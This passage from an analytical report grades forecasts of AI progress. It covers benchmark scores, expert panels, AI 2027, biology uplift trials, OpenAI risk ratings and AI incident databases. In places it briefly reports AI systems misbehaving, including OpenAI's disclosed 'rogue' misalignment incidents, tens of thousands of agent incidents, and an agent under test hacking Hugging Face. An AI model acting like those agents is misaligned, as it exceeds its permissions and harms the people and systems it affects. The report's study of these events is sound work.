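They then used release dates and Elo ratings, which are public for nearly all leading models, to forecast scores for January 2026. For SWE-bench Verified they predicted 87% with the best available agent software. The result at the end of 2025 was 80.9%, so the curve missed by 6 points, slightly less than the survey's median. For RE-Bench they predicted 0.73, and the result was 1.13. The survey's median of 1.1 was far better. (Both the curve and the survey were too low on Cybench, the hacking benchmark.)

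The backtest gave little warning of the RE-Bench miss. Some of its test periods lasted only two months, and Pimpale and colleagues acknowledge that they have little evidence about longer ones. Their RE-Bench data came from eight models that METR had tested without trying hard to get their best performance. The method also did not account for models that improve by reasoning longer before answering, which Pimpale and colleagues had flagged as a reason to expect faster progress.

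The probability distribution for when RE-Bench scores would reach 1 was more accurate than the single best guess. The best guess was around December 2026, with a 95% interval from August 2025 to May 2033. The actual date fell inside that interval, but this is weak evidence of accuracy because the interval spanned almost eight years.

### Forecasts that events have overtaken

LEAP, a panel that the Forecasting Research Institute started in June 2025, is the largest continuing source of expert forecasts. Its 339 experts are computer scientists, economists, policy specialists and people working in the AI industry (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025, *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*). The panel also has 60 superforecasters and about 1,400 members of the public. Each monthly survey has five or six questions. Experts earn about $167 per survey and can win prizes for accuracy. For questions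 about quantities, they usually give their 25th, 50th and 75th percentiles.

AI has already reached or approached several of the panel's forecasts, years early in some cases.

| Question | When asked | Median expert | Progress so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best FrontierMath score by the end of 2030 | Mid-2025 | 75% | 94% by September 2026 |
| Best score on LiveCodeBench Pro (Hard), a programming test, in 2026 | Late 2025 | 14% | 33% soon after the survey closed |
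| Same test by the end of 2030 | Late 2025 | 33% | As above |
| Longest task an AI completes 80% of the time, by the end of 2026 | April–May 2026 | 3.4 hours | 3.1 hours by 8 May 2026 |

The FrontierMath progress is from Todd's *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026), and the programming results are from the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI*. A reader noted there that the programming set had only 15 problems, of which OpenAI's GPT-5.2 solved five, so one more correct answer would have added almost 7 percentage points. The time horizon is from the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026). The best horizon was 1.5 hours when that survey opened and had doubled before the survey closed.

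Lists like this exaggerate how pessimistic the forecasters were. A record score can only rise, so a forecast can prove too low before its deadline but can't prove too high until the deadline arrives. Suppose a panel makes 20 unbiased median forecasts, of which 10 will turn out too low and 10 too high. Halfway to the deadline, scores might have passed four of them, and a reader would see four underestimates and no overestimates.

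The FrontierMath miss is too large to dismiss this way. The final result can't be below 94% or above 100%, so the median expert's error will be between 19 and 25 points. Only 23% of the experts gave a median of 90% or more. The public's median was 50%, so its error will be at least 44 points. The institute has said that the median expert seems to be substantially underestimating progress on the programming test, but it doesn't appear to have published a full accuracy report for LEAP.

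Some LEAP forecasts will be hard to interpret even when they resolve. One question asked experts what percentage of panelists will choose "rapid" as the best description of AI progress at the end of 2030. The average answer was 23%, which Murphy and colleagues report as the average expert's probability of "rapid" progress by 2030. But an expert who is certain that 23% of the panel will choose "rapid", and that most of the rest will choose "moderate", would also answer 23%, while thinking it very unlikely that most panelists will choose "rapid".

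### A solved problem that resolves No

LEAP also asked whether AI would solve, or substantially help solve, one of the Millennium Prize Problems, seven mathematical problems the Clay Mathematics Institute selected in 2000. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Wave 2* (2025), the median expert gave a 10% chance by the end of 2027, 20% by 2030 and 60% by 2040. For 2030, a quarter of experts gave 50% or more and another quarter gave 10% or less. Many doubters argued that AI could apply known techniques but not produce the new concepts such problems require.

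In September 2026 OpenAI published a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid flow. AI agents found the proof and a computer checked it, according to Live Science's *Why would you ruin your career?* (2026). But Todd notes that formal validation could take several years, and the 2027 question will almost certainly resolve No. The Forecasting Research Institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts* explains that a solution counts only once the Clay Institute accepts it. That requires publication, a wait of at least two years and general acceptance by mathematicians. Five specialists must also agree that AI's part was original and important, and that the solution would probably have been impossible without it.

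Dan Mayland, the superforecaster in that interview, noticed the two-year wait and gave a 2% probability for 2027, which will earn an excellent Brier score of 0.0004. The median expert's 10% will score 0.01. Someone who foresaw the proof but overlooked the wait, and so answered 90%, would score 0.81. Benjamin Todd, a writer on AI who sits on the panel, calls his own 7% "woefully off". It was far off as a forecast of the mathematics, but it will score 0.005 because LEAP's rules include the wait.

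The 2030 question is still open. The Clay Institute could accept a 2026 solution by then, but it took seven years after publication to accept the only earlier solution to a Millennium problem. Mayland gave 40% for 2030, and his score will now depend mostly on how quickly a committee reviews the solution. LEAP could have avoided this by also asking when a correct proof would first appear.

Researchers outside the panel were further off. Todd cites a December 2024 survey in which more than 1,000 published AI researchers gave a median date of about 2054 for AI to solve a problem of this kind.

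### AI 2027 and its pace

The scenario *AI 2027*, published in April 2025, gives dates for benchmark scores, company revenues and other figures. Two of its writers, Lifland and Kokotajlo, graded its figures for 2025 in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) by comparing the real pace of progress with the scenario's pace. A multiplier of 1 means that progress is on schedule, and 0.5 means that it is half as fast as in the scenario. For example, the scenario has a leading company valued at $500 billion in June 2025, and OpenAI reached that value by October. Counting from April, this took about six months instead of about two, so the multiplier is roughly one third.

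Lifland and Kokotajlo estimated that progress was running at about 0.65 times the scenario's pace, based on averages across categories of prediction that ranged from 0.58 to 0.66. The mean across individual predictions was 0.75 and the median was 0.84, but Lifland and Kokotajlo consider these worse indicators. In July 2026, with more data, they put the pace at about 0.75. Some figures were ahead of schedule, such as OpenAI's annualised revenue, which reached about $20 billion when the scenario had $18 billion. SWE-bench Verified was far behind. The scenario had the score rising from 72% to 85% by mid-2025, but the best score was 74.5%.

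The grade for coding time horizons depends on which forecast is used. Progress was 1.04 times as fast as a central path from the forecasters' April 2025 model, but only 0.66 times as fast as the path on their published graph, which contained an error. A backtest should grade the forecast readers could see at the time, which favours using the 0.66 figure.

The multiplier is a useful description, but it isn't a proper score, because it involves no probabilities and errors in opposite directions can cancel out. If one milestone arrives at half its predicted pace and another at one and a half times its predicted pace, the average is 1, the same as if both predictions had been exactly right.

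It also rewards forecasters for stating dates they don't believe. Suppose a forecaster thinks a milestone will take 6 months with probability 40%, 12 months with probability 30% and 24 months with probability 30%. If she states the most likely time, 6 months, the multiplier will be 1, 0.5 or 0.25, with an average of 0.625. She would look too optimistic even if her probabilities were right. To get an average of 1, she would have to say 9.6 months, which is not her mode, median (12 months) or mean (13.2 months). Since *AI 2027* describes the most likely course of events, a pace of 0.65 or 0.75 doesn't show that its authors were biased.

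The multiplier also predicted later progress poorly. In February 2026, Lifland and Kokotajlo used the 0.65 pace, adjusted for slower growth in computing power and staff, to project that the scenario's takeoff from automated coding to superintelligence would run from mid-2028 to mid-2030. By November they expected events much sooner. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) responded to METR's estimate that Anthropic was progressing about twice as fast as its historical rate. They calculated that AI itself accounted for a 1.7-fold acceleration, a level reached five months earlier than in *AI 2027*. They all now expect that by the end of 2027 a company would rather lose all its human researchers than its AI ones.

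Less than three months earlier, even the most aggressive version of their own model had given a probability below 4% to an acceleration of 1.7 or more by November 2026. If the estimate is right, the model's log score is above 3.2. But METR said it wouldn't be surprised by an overall speed-up anywhere from 1.3 to 3, so the outcome used to score the model is very uncertain.

### Forecasters who graded themselves

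In January 2026, Ajeya Cotra chose five kinds of task, such as playing video games and organising events. For each, she named one milestone that she thought AI had about an 80% chance of reaching by the end of the year, and a harder one that she gave about a 20% chance. She graded all ten in August, with help from two AI models, and concluded in Planned Obsolescence (2026) that AI was reaching milestones 30% to 50% faster than she had predicted.

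Cotra's list doesn't clearly support that. She gave five tasks an 80% chance and five a 20% chance, which implies about five successes by December. By mid-August, AI had clearly done two of them, finishing a Pokémon game and solving the hardest problem of the 2026 mathematical olympiad. It could probably also make a simple story-based game. Cotra counted a publishable mathematics paper, to which she had given 20%, as achieved "in spirit", because AI had found the results but might not have been able to write them up. Two to four successes with more than four months left is roughly what a calibrated forecaster would expect. Cotra also warns that she chose tasks that were easy to specify, and that such tasks tend to be easier for AI.

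Todd's record is similar. He predicted a best score of 32% on FrontierMath by the end of 2026, but it was already 40% a year earlier. He did better on time horizons, where his prediction of 6 hours by the end of 2026 seemed on track in October. Three of his five forecasts were within his intervals, and the other two were too low. If the intervals run between the 25th and 75th percentiles, as LEAP requests, a calibrated forecaster would miss about half the time. Two misses are also quite likely to be in the same direction by chance.

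Todd gives two reasons for his errors. AI progress sped up in 2024, and in early 2025 nobody could tell whether the faster trend would last, so he often forecast something halfway between the old trend and the new one, but the new one continued. He had also thought of benchmark scores as rising by the same number of percentage points at each step, when a rise from 2% to 4% takes about as much progress as one from 10% to 20%.

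### Bias, or one surprise counted many times

If the faster trend explains Todd's misses, it probably explains many other people's misses too. The same advances raised scores in mathematics and programming, and may also have made AI companies' revenue grow faster.

How strongly the tournament's four AI questions count against the forecasters depends on whether the outcomes shared a cause. If the outcomes were independent, the superforecasters' probabilities would imply a 1 in 32,000 chance of all four, which would be overwhelming evidence against their forecasts. If the outcomes all depended on one development, the chance could be as high as that of the least likely outcome, 2.3%, or about 1 in 43. The corresponding figures for the experts are about 1 in 500 and 1 in 12. The true chance for each group is presumably between its two figures, but nobody has measured the correlations.

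Together, the records may contain only three separate surprises: the rapid gains in mathematics around 2022, the faster trend from 2024, and the acceleration that METR reported in 2026. An unbiased forecaster would have a one in eight chance of underestimating progress all three times.

The evidence of bias is stronger for superforecasters. Their forecasts were too low in both of Steinhardt's contests. In the tournament, their forecasts for MATH were too low again, although by October 2022 anyone could have known that the first contest's forecasts had been badly wrong. Machine-learning researchers adjusted after the first contest, which suggests that forecasters could have learned from its results.

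The tournament's participants overestimated progress in climate technology, so their underestimation of AI progress doesn't seem to come from a general scepticism about technology. The median superforecaster expected machines to capture 0.32 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air in 2024, and the median expert expected 0.60 million, but the actual figure was 0.01 million. Perhaps people expect most technologies to advance at a moderate speed, which is too slow for AI and too fast for carbon capture.

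The evidence is weaker for AI experts. AI Digest's respondents, many of whom worked in AI, were close on two benchmarks, too low on OSWorld and too high on SWE-bench Verified. Raising every forecast to correct for past underestimates could also make some forecasts less accurate. Respondents who answered the FrontierMath question after the o3 announcement seem to have reacted to a sudden jump by expecting too much further progress.

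### Records that could be scored again

Full probability distributions would help to distinguish bias from a shared surprise. If a forecaster is biased low, outcomes should keep landing in the upper half of her distributions, even in ordinary years. If a surprise caused her errors, the high outcomes should cluster around the time of that surprise, and outcomes at other times should be spread evenly across her distributions. The existing records vary in how much of this anyone could check.

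| Record | What forecasters gave | Suitable score |
|---|---|---|
| Steinhardt's contests | Whole distributions | CRPS or log score |
| 2022 tournament | Probabilities of the AI outcomes, by group | Log score |
| AI Digest, 2025 | Medians, with optional 80% intervals | Pinball loss |
| LEAP | Three percentiles, or a probability | Pinball loss or Brier score, at the deadline |
| Pimpale and colleagues | 10,000 simulated dates for each target score | CRPS |
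| *AI 2027* | One path | None that is proper |
| Cotra, 2026 | Ten probabilities | Brier score, at the end of the year |

LEAP has the most forecasters and looks furthest ahead, but its percentiles stop at the 75th. If a result is far above that, we can't tell from the panel's answers whether the experts gave it a one-in-five chance or a one-in-a-thousand chance. Murphy and colleagues publish whole distributions, which they make by fitting a curve to each expert's three percentiles and mixing the curves. But the upper tail depends on their choice of curve, and they note that mixing well-calibrated forecasts in this way produces a miscalibrated one. A poor CRPS for the mixture might therefore be due to the method rather than the experts' forecasts. Asking for a 95th percentile as well would add one number per question for each panelist.

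## How accurate have forecasts of dangerous capabilities been?

Far fewer forecasts of dangerous capabilities have resolved than forecasts of general ability, and the errors go in both directions. In biology, forecasters expected AI to take years longer than it did to match experts on a written test, but they also expected it to help beginners in a laboratory much more than it did. Forecasts of hacking ability and of company risk ratings were mostly too low, though this is based on only a handful of outcomes.

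### A virology test

The survey in which experts estimated the annual risk of a human-caused epidemic also asked when AI would match the best of five teams of virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test, a set of questions about fixing problems in laboratory experiments. Williams and colleagues surveyed 46 experts and 22 superforecasters, and the median respondent expected this after 2030. The researchers then compared AI with the teams and found that OpenAI's o3 model had matched the best one by April 2025. According to Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*, AI had probably also reached a second ability the survey asked about, giving strong answers to long-form questions about biological threats.

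An error of more than five years looks terrible, although someone whose median was 2032 might still have given 2025 a 15% chance. The error may also have had little to do with the speed of progress, because some respondents may have misjudged how good existing models already were. Williams and colleagues made the comparison with the teams only after the survey, so respondents apparently had no earlier result to extrapolate from and had to guess.

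The median expert put the annual epidemic risk at 0.3%, or 1.5% if AI had the ability, and the median superforecaster put it at 0.38%, or 0.7% with the ability, according to *AI and Biological Risk*, a post on the blog Forecasting AI Futures. That condition has now been met, so the higher forecasts are the ones to grade after 2028, the year they cover. But respondents who expected the ability in the 2030s had to imagine much faster AI progress to answer the conditional question, and may have raised their forecasts partly for that reason.

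### Beginners in a laboratory

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman et al., 2026) reports a randomised trial by the nonprofit Active Site. The trial gave 153 people with little laboratory experience eight weeks to attempt five tasks without human guidance. Of these, 77 chosen at random could use the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with safety classifiers switched off. The other 76 had only the internet. The main outcome was how many people completed three core tasks, which together model the production of a virus. The staff who assessed the samples did not know which group each came from.

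*How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, by Parry, Williams and colleagues, reports forecasts that 30 superforecasters, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists made before the results were known. The table gives their median forecasts.

| Group | Success with internet only | Success with models | Implied gain | Implied ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 8% | 16% | 8 points | 2.0 |
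| Biosecurity experts | Between the other two groups | Between the other two groups | | |
| Virologists | 30% | 40% | 10 points | 1.3 |
| All 77 forecasters | 12% | 27% | 15 points | 2.3 |
| Result | 6.6% (5 of 76) | 5.2% (4 of 77) | −1.4 points | 0.8 |

With so few successes, chance could account for some of the forecasting errors. Five of the 76 people in the internet group succeeded, which is compatible with a true rate between 2.2% and 14.7% (a 95% interval), so the overall forecast of 12% for that group may have been about right. For the group with models, the interval is 1.4% to 12.8%, far below the forecast of 27%. Even if that group's true rate had been the 16% that superforecasters predicted, the probability of four or fewer successes would have been only 0.4%.

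Whether forecasters also overestimated the uplift depends on how it is measured. The difference between the groups' success rates has a 95% interval of roughly −10 to +7 percentage points, which excludes the 15 points that the overall medians imply. But Hong and colleagues give an interval of 0.24 to 2.62 for the ratio of the success rates, which includes the 2.3 that the medians imply. The trial therefore can't rule out that models double a beginner's chances.

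Other results from the trial suggest some benefit. People with models got further on 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked. Hong and colleagues also pooled all the tasks and estimate that models multiply success on a typical task by 1.42 (95% interval 0.74 to 2.62). They chose this pooled analysis after seeing how few people had finished, so it is weaker evidence than the main comparison.

The trial's designers had been even more optimistic than the forecasters. They chose the sample size by assuming that 18.8% of participants would succeed without models and 40.4% with them. Fewer participants in the internet group succeeded than they had assumed, so the sample was too small, and the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

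### Who predicted the trial best

Superforecasters predicted the success rates most accurately. Their median for the group with models was 11 percentage points too high, while the virologists' was 35 points too high. Perhaps the virologists had forgotten how hard the work is for a beginner.

The differences between the groups of forecasters are uncertain, particularly because only 17 virologists took part. Parry and colleagues found no differences that were statistically significant at the 5% level. The closest was the virologists' high forecast for people with models (p = 0.065). When Parry and colleagues repeatedly resampled the forecasters at random, the three groups stayed in the same order more than 75% of the time.

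They also scored everyone on 12 questions with known answers. The top 15 scorers were 10 superforecasters and five biosecurity experts. If accuracy didn't depend on group, there would be only a 1.5% chance of having no virologists in the top 15.

This is decent evidence that the virologists did worse on this trial, but weak evidence about other forecasts. Beginners found the work harder than almost everyone expected, so people who gave low forecasts probably did well on many of the 12 questions at once. In the 2022 tournament, superforecasters gave too little probability to rapid AI progress and did worse than experts on the AI questions. A tendency to expect less to happen could explain both results.

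Which group was more accurate also depends on the quantity being forecast. The virologists' medians imply that models would multiply success by 1.3, and the superforecasters' medians imply 2.0. The pooled estimate was 1.42, so the virologists were closer, although a ratio of two medians isn't necessarily the ratio that a typical member of the group had in mind. The trial supports preferring the superforecasters' answers on how many beginners can do the work, but it gives no reason to prefer them on how much AI helps.

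### Why the two biology forecasts missed in opposite directions

One possible explanation is that the virology test doesn't measure how much a model helps beginners. Hong and colleagues point out that experts write such tests in technical language. A beginner may not know what to ask and may not notice when an answer is wrong. Participants in both groups of the trial named YouTube as their most helpful resource, perhaps because a video can show a technique that is hard to describe.

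Other evidence also suggests that AI helps less with lab work than with desk work. Hall, in *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments*, describes a report by Google, Google DeepMind and MIT which found that researchers use AI a lot but it helps them less in the lab. OpenAI's *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science* acknowledges that existing benchmarks, built around images selected for scientific papers, may miss the ambiguity of everyday lab evidence.

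Another explanation is that beginners use the models badly. Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) tested this in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, using computer-based problems that included the virology test. Beginners with models were 4.16 times as accurate as beginners without them (95% interval 2.63 to 6.87). They also beat experts on three of the four benchmarks with expert scores. But the models often scored higher alone than with a beginner using them, so the beginners were not getting the best results the models could produce.

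Poor use can't be the whole explanation, because beginners who used the models imperfectly still gained a great deal on written problems. Only 10 people did most of those problems, however, so the size of the gain is uncertain. In the laboratory trial, people who used the models more did not do significantly better at growing cells, the only task with enough successes to check. The odds of success were 1.39 times as high for each step up in use, but the interval, 0.71 to 2.73, is too wide to show whether heavier use helps.

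The age of the models doesn't explain the contrast either. o3 matched the virologists in April 2025, and participants in the trial could use it that summer. But the models' age matters a great deal to anyone applying the trial's result to today's systems.

In *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, written for the biosecurity organisation SecureBio and the research institute RAND, Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026) re-examined the participants' conversations and notebooks. The original analysis had counted 56 people in the group with models as getting one planning step right, a step done entirely on a computer. They found that only 29 had used a workable plan in their last attempt, often because a model had given them bad advice. Twelve people finished the task, which is 21% of the original 56 but 41% of the 29 with a workable plan.

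A lack of manual skill may therefore have held people back less than the original figures suggested, although nobody knows how the people with bad plans would have done with good ones. Rodriguez and colleagues report that 2026 models no longer make several of these mistakes and handle poorly written prompts better. They expect a new trial could find more uplift.

The contrast probably has several causes. Written tests leave out the physical work, and they did not show that the models would give bad advice on some of the desk work. Hong and colleagues cite research showing that forecasters tend to overestimate treatment effects in social science, and the same tendency may have contributed here. Active Site first approached the Forecasting Research Institute in August 2025, months after o3's result on the virology test. Forecasters who had just seen AI do better than expected on a benchmark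 might have raised their forecasts for the laboratory too far, though nobody has tested this.

No one appears to have published a repeat of the trial with 2026 models, but Parry and colleagues have already collected forecasts for one. They surveyed most of their forecasters again after telling them the trial's results. The median forecast was that 7% of people with models would succeed in a 2026 repeat and 11% in a 2030 one. Half of the forecasters gave between 6% and 7.5% for 2026. In a group of 77 people, the two ends of that range differ by only about one person, so a repeat of the same size could hardly distinguish between these forecasts. Reliably detecting a rise from the internet group's 6.6% to 11% would take about 510 people in each group. A result of 20% or more would show that most of these forecasters had guessed too low this time.

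### OpenAI's risk ratings

The AI Digest survey asked about four of OpenAI's risk categories. Three of the questions resolved, and the fourth did not because OpenAI dropped the category, persuasion. The table uses the median forecasts from Epoch AI.

| Rating reached by the end of 2025 | Median forecast | Ruling | Brier score | Log score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medium for cybersecurity | 60% | Yes | 0.160 | 0.51 |
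| Medium for autonomy | 65% | Yes | 0.123 | 0.43 |
| High for CBRN | 30% | Yes | 0.490 | 1.20 |
| Average | | | 0.258 | 0.72 |

The median forecasts did slightly worse than answering 50% every time, which would have given a Brier score of 0.25 and a log loss of 0.69. This result depends on a disputed ruling on the CBRN question. If the organisers had left that question unscored, as they had planned, the average Brier score would have been 0.141, clearly better than 0.25.

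All three questions also resolved Yes, so forecasting 100% each time would have scored best. Anyone who expected ratings to rise would have done well, so these results can't show whether a forecaster can tell when ratings won't rise.

Two OpenAI system cards confirm the cybersecurity and autonomy rulings. The *o3-mini system card* calls o3-mini the first model to reach Medium for autonomy and rates it Low for cybersecurity. The *Deep research System Card*, dated 25 February 2025, gives Medium in all four categories. Both questions therefore resolved about five weeks after the survey closed, so they tested forecasts of OpenAI's next releases more than of a year's progress.

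The May 2025 update by Binksmith and colleagues misstates the survey's starting levels. It gives Medium for cybersecurity and Low for CBRN, but the o3-mini card and the wording of the questions both indicate Low for cybersecurity and Medium for CBRN, as Epoch AI reports. A no-change baseline calculated from the update would start from the wrong levels.

The CBRN rating is harder to interpret. OpenAI's *o3 and o4-mini system card*, the first under the company's new framework, rated both models below High in every category. As a precaution, the company treated its next agent as High for biology and chemistry in July 2025. OpenAI's *ChatGPT agent* card says the company did not have "definitive evidence" that the model could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm, which is the company's threshold for High.

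A respondent who gave 30% because she doubted that AI would help novices that much in 2025 may have been right about the ability, even though OpenAI did issue the rating. Epoch AI concludes that respondents underestimated how much models could help people with biology, and notes that this seems in line with the biorisk study. But that study compared a model's answers with the virologists' and didn't measure how much the model helped anyone. The laboratory trial did measure this. It was under way when OpenAI issued the rating, and people with models succeeded less often than forecasters expected. GPT-5.2 may meet the old definition of High, as Epoch AI says, but it is newer than any model in the trial, so checking would take another trial.

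### Hacking tests and real hacking

AI Digest's respondents expected the best score on Cybench, a set of 40 hacking challenges, to be 62% by the end of 2025. It was 82%, their largest error on any of the five benchmarks that Epoch AI lists. Cotra notes in Planned Obsolescence that Anthropic left out one challenge, so the winning model's score was 32 out of 39. Including the missing challenge would have changed the score only slightly, to 80% or 82.5%.

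An outdated starting point could explain about half of the error. The organisers told respondents that the best score so far was 35%, but a US government institute had already measured 45% for OpenAI's o1 model. Respondents expected a rise of 27 points, which would have produced a forecast of 72% if they had started from 45%.

Epoch AI read the few dozen written explanations and found two other likely reasons. Some respondents did not extend the existing trend, and many expected companies to avoid publishing high hacking scores because such scores would attract scrutiny. The second group was forecasting what companies would publish, so their low forecasts are weak evidence of how capable they thought AI would be.

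Scores on hacking tests can also jump with a single release. Axios' *New OpenAI models likely pose "high" cybersecurity risk, company says* (2025) reports that GPT-5 scored 27% on a hacking exercise in August 2025 and GPT-5.1-Codex-Max scored 76% in November. Accurate forecasts for the end of October and the end of November would therefore have been very different. Comparing scores across exercises is also risky. OpenAI's Deep Research scored 70% on the company's professional-level hacking test early in 2025. The newer GPT-5 is unlikely to have been so much worse, so its August score presumably comes from a different or harder set of tasks.

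In the same report, OpenAI said it was planning as though each new model could reach High capability in cybersecurity, but it gave no probability or deadline to score.

There are even fewer forecasts of real-world hacking ability to grade, although several relevant events happened in 2026. Anthropic reported that its Claude Mythos Preview model had found thousands of previously unknown software flaws on its own. Some readers of *AI 2027* have matched this to Agent-2, a fictional model that the scenario places in early 2027. If they are right, hacking ability arrived earlier than the scenario predicted, while most of the benchmark scores it predicted arrived late. But they made the match after the event, and the scenario makes dozens of claims, some of which would probably look accurate by chance. No large panel appears to have given a probability beforehand for Mythos Preview's discoveries,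 or for the hack of Hugging Face by an agent that OpenAI was testing, so there are no panel forecasts of either event to score.

### Too few outcomes to rank anyone

AI Digest's next survey will eventually add some results. AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* says that the survey closed on 25 January and covers benchmark scores, revenues, uplift and public opinion. The organisers do not appear to have published any interim rulings on biology or hacking. Manifold's *What will be the highest Epoch Capabilities Index score in 2026?* copies one survey question and uses the scores reported as of 31 December. It leaves the final decision to Eli Lifland, who may also count a model tested after the year ends. Lifland stayed anonymous on the 2025 leaderboard because he was in charge of the rulings and had chosen the scoring method.

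The main record so far consists of seven outcomes: the virology test, the success rates of the trial's two groups, three OpenAI ratings and one Cybench score. The trial also has some secondary questions, but they concern the same 153 people. The seven outcomes are not independent and probably amount to four separate tests at most. Better coding ability probably helped raise the cybersecurity rating, the autonomy rating and the Cybench score, and the trial's two success rates both depended on how hard the tasks were.

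There is too little evidence to rank the groups of forecasters. Superforecasters and biology experts both answered the virology question, and both expected AI to take much longer than it did. Only the trial shows a difference between the two groups. AI Digest's respondents were a separate group and did not, as a group, answer either of the biology studies' questions. Among them, people who expected human-level AI by 2030 did about as well overall as people who expected it later.

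Some individuals did well, but their results have the same weakness as the superforecasters'. Three AI Futures Project staff members finished 10th, 16th and 41st of 413 on the 2025 leaderboard. They did particularly well on Cybench, where progress was faster than most respondents expected, and worst relative to other forecasters on RE-Bench and SWE-bench Verified, where they overestimated progress. People who generally expect fast progress would show this pattern even without special insight into hacking.

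Even winning four out of four independent tests would be weak evidence that one group forecasts better than another. If the two were equally good, a group named in advance would win all four by luck one time in 16 (about 6%). It would take five wins out of five to bring that chance below 5%. Both groups would also have to answer the same questions, including some where AI does less than expected, so that a group couldn't win just by always forecasting high.

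## Can incident forecasts be tested against incident records?

Forecasts of dangerous capabilities can be tested against only a handful of outcomes, but databases of AI incidents hold thousands of entries, and a forecaster who predicts the yearly count gets a result every year. However, an entry shows only that someone noticed a harm, linked it to AI and wrote about it. The chance that a harm gets recorded in this way can change a great deal even if the harm stays the same.

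### Who puts incidents in the databases

The AI Incident Database relies on contributors, who mostly submit news articles they happen to come across. By spring 2026 it had received 5,866 submissions, 4,932 of them from 123 named people, according to *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring*. At that point the database held 1,460 incidents. Human editors decide what counts as a separate incident, and sometimes group related events under one title.

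The OECD's monitor is mostly automated. A news service groups articles about the same event, and language models sort the groups into incidents, hazards and irrelevant stories. In spring 2026 the monitor listed 9,218 incidents and 5,312 hazards. The software uses a four-day window, so a story that returns to the news weeks later, perhaps because of a lawsuit, can be counted as a second incident. The monitor also includes articles about general patterns. The evidence can also be weak. The software classed one account of job losses as an incident even though its output described the account as "unverified and anonymous".

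In one search, the framework's researchers looked for cases in which chatbots encouraged, or failed to discourage, suicide or self-harm among US users.

| Measure | 2024 | 2025 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matching entries, OECD monitor | 8 | 77 | × 9.6 |
| Separate cases among those entries | 1 | 3 | × 3 |
| Matching entries, AI Incident Database | 2 | 12 | × 6 |
| Estimated conversations with such a response | 2.4 million | 4 million | × 1.7 |
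| Estimated share of relevant conversations | 60% | 33% | × 0.56 |

Someone who had predicted a ninefold rise and someone who had predicted safer chatbots could both claim to be right. (The last two rows are rough, because they apply OpenAI's figures to every company's chatbots.)

*Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* also lists as unsolved the question of whether a recurring failure is one incident or many. The answer can greatly change an incident count. Marcus (2026), in *AI agent incident toll has risen to tens of thousands*, relays an Axios report that AI companies had found tens of thousands of incidents involving their agents, most with no known real-world harm. The AI Incident Database listed fewer than 1,700 incidents of all kinds at the time.

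### From harm to record

A simple model separates the causes of a rising count:

recorded incidents = harmful events × share detected × share of those reported.

An event is detected if someone notices the harm and recognises AI's part in it, and reported if an account of it reaches the database and fits the database's definition. Suppose 1,000 harmful events happen in a year, 40% are detected, and 25% of those are reported, which makes 100 entries. The next year only 900 happen, but the shares rise to 50% and 40%, which makes 180 entries. A forecast of 180 entries for the second year would be exactly right, but it would be a mistake to read it as a warning of growing harm, because the number of harmful events fell.

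The framework divides the process between a harm occurring and being recorded in the database into six steps. If 70% of cases pass each step, 12% reach the database. If 75% pass each step, 18% do, so an improvement of five percentage points at every step raises the number of recorded cases by half.

Companies can also change the incident count by changing what they disclose. In September 2026, OpenAI introduced a framework for reporting misalignment and disclosed six incidents with it (Wheatley 2026, *OpenAI unveils new framework for reporting 'AI misalignment'*). In October it disclosed four more. *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (Forlini 2026) notes that the company rated two of them critical but had not discovered or disclosed them until months after they happened. A forecaster who predicted a jump in such incidents for autumn 2026 would have been partly predicting OpenAI's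 disclosure policy.

### Correcting for delay and use

Health agencies know that last week's count of infections is incomplete, so they estimate the missing cases from past delays. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* does the same for AI incidents. If F(d) is the share of incidents that reach the record within d days, then

estimated incidents = recorded incidents / F(d).

For self-driving cars, the delays between incidents and their entry in the database fit a log-normal curve with a median of about 17 days and a very long tail. On this curve, about 59% of incidents are recorded within 30 days, so ten recorded incidents from a month ago suggest that about 17 happened. If incidents happen evenly through a year, the database would have about 77% of them when the year ends and 91% a year later. Late entries alone would therefore raise the count for that year by about 17%.

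Our World in Data's *Global annual number of reported artificial intelligence incidents and controversies* (2025) warns that counts for past years keep changing. In September 2026 the AI Incident Database added a Kansas police officer's misuse of a licence-plate system, which local news had covered in 2022. It also added a 2024 knife attack in Zürich, after an indictment stated that the attacker had used ChatGPT to plan it. A forecasting question about incidents in 2026 therefore needs a cutoff date for late additions, such as 31 December 2027.

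The correction assumes that delays stay the same. For deepfakes since 2021, the median delay is one day. In MIT's incident tracker, systems that generate video, voice or images now account for about half of reported incidents. As such cases become more common, the average delay shrinks, and a correction based on old delays will add incidents that never happened.

Dividing incident counts by use helps show whether a system is becoming more dangerous or just more common. Companies testing self-driving cars in California have to report their mileage. Between December 2020 and November 2024 they drove 23.4 million autonomous miles, and the AI Incident Database recorded 39 incidents, or 1.67 per million miles. The monthly count was flat while the rate per mile fell, which suggests growing use kept the count up. But the fall in the rate could easily be chance (p = 0.27), and some of the incidents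 happened outside California.

California also requires companies to report every collision within ten days, so we can check the database against a nearly complete record. The two monthly counts are only weakly correlated (0.12), and shifting one series by up to six months to allow for delay never raises the correlation above 0.20. When Cruise suspended its cars in October 2023, its collisions fell almost to zero, but the database's count rose because of the news coverage. Most kinds of AI harm have no mandatory record, so nobody can make the same check for them.

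### A forecast with three test years

In January 2026 a team that had met through a hackathon published a forecast of the AI Incident Database's yearly totals. It uses Poisson regression, a standard method for counts of independent events. In simplified form,

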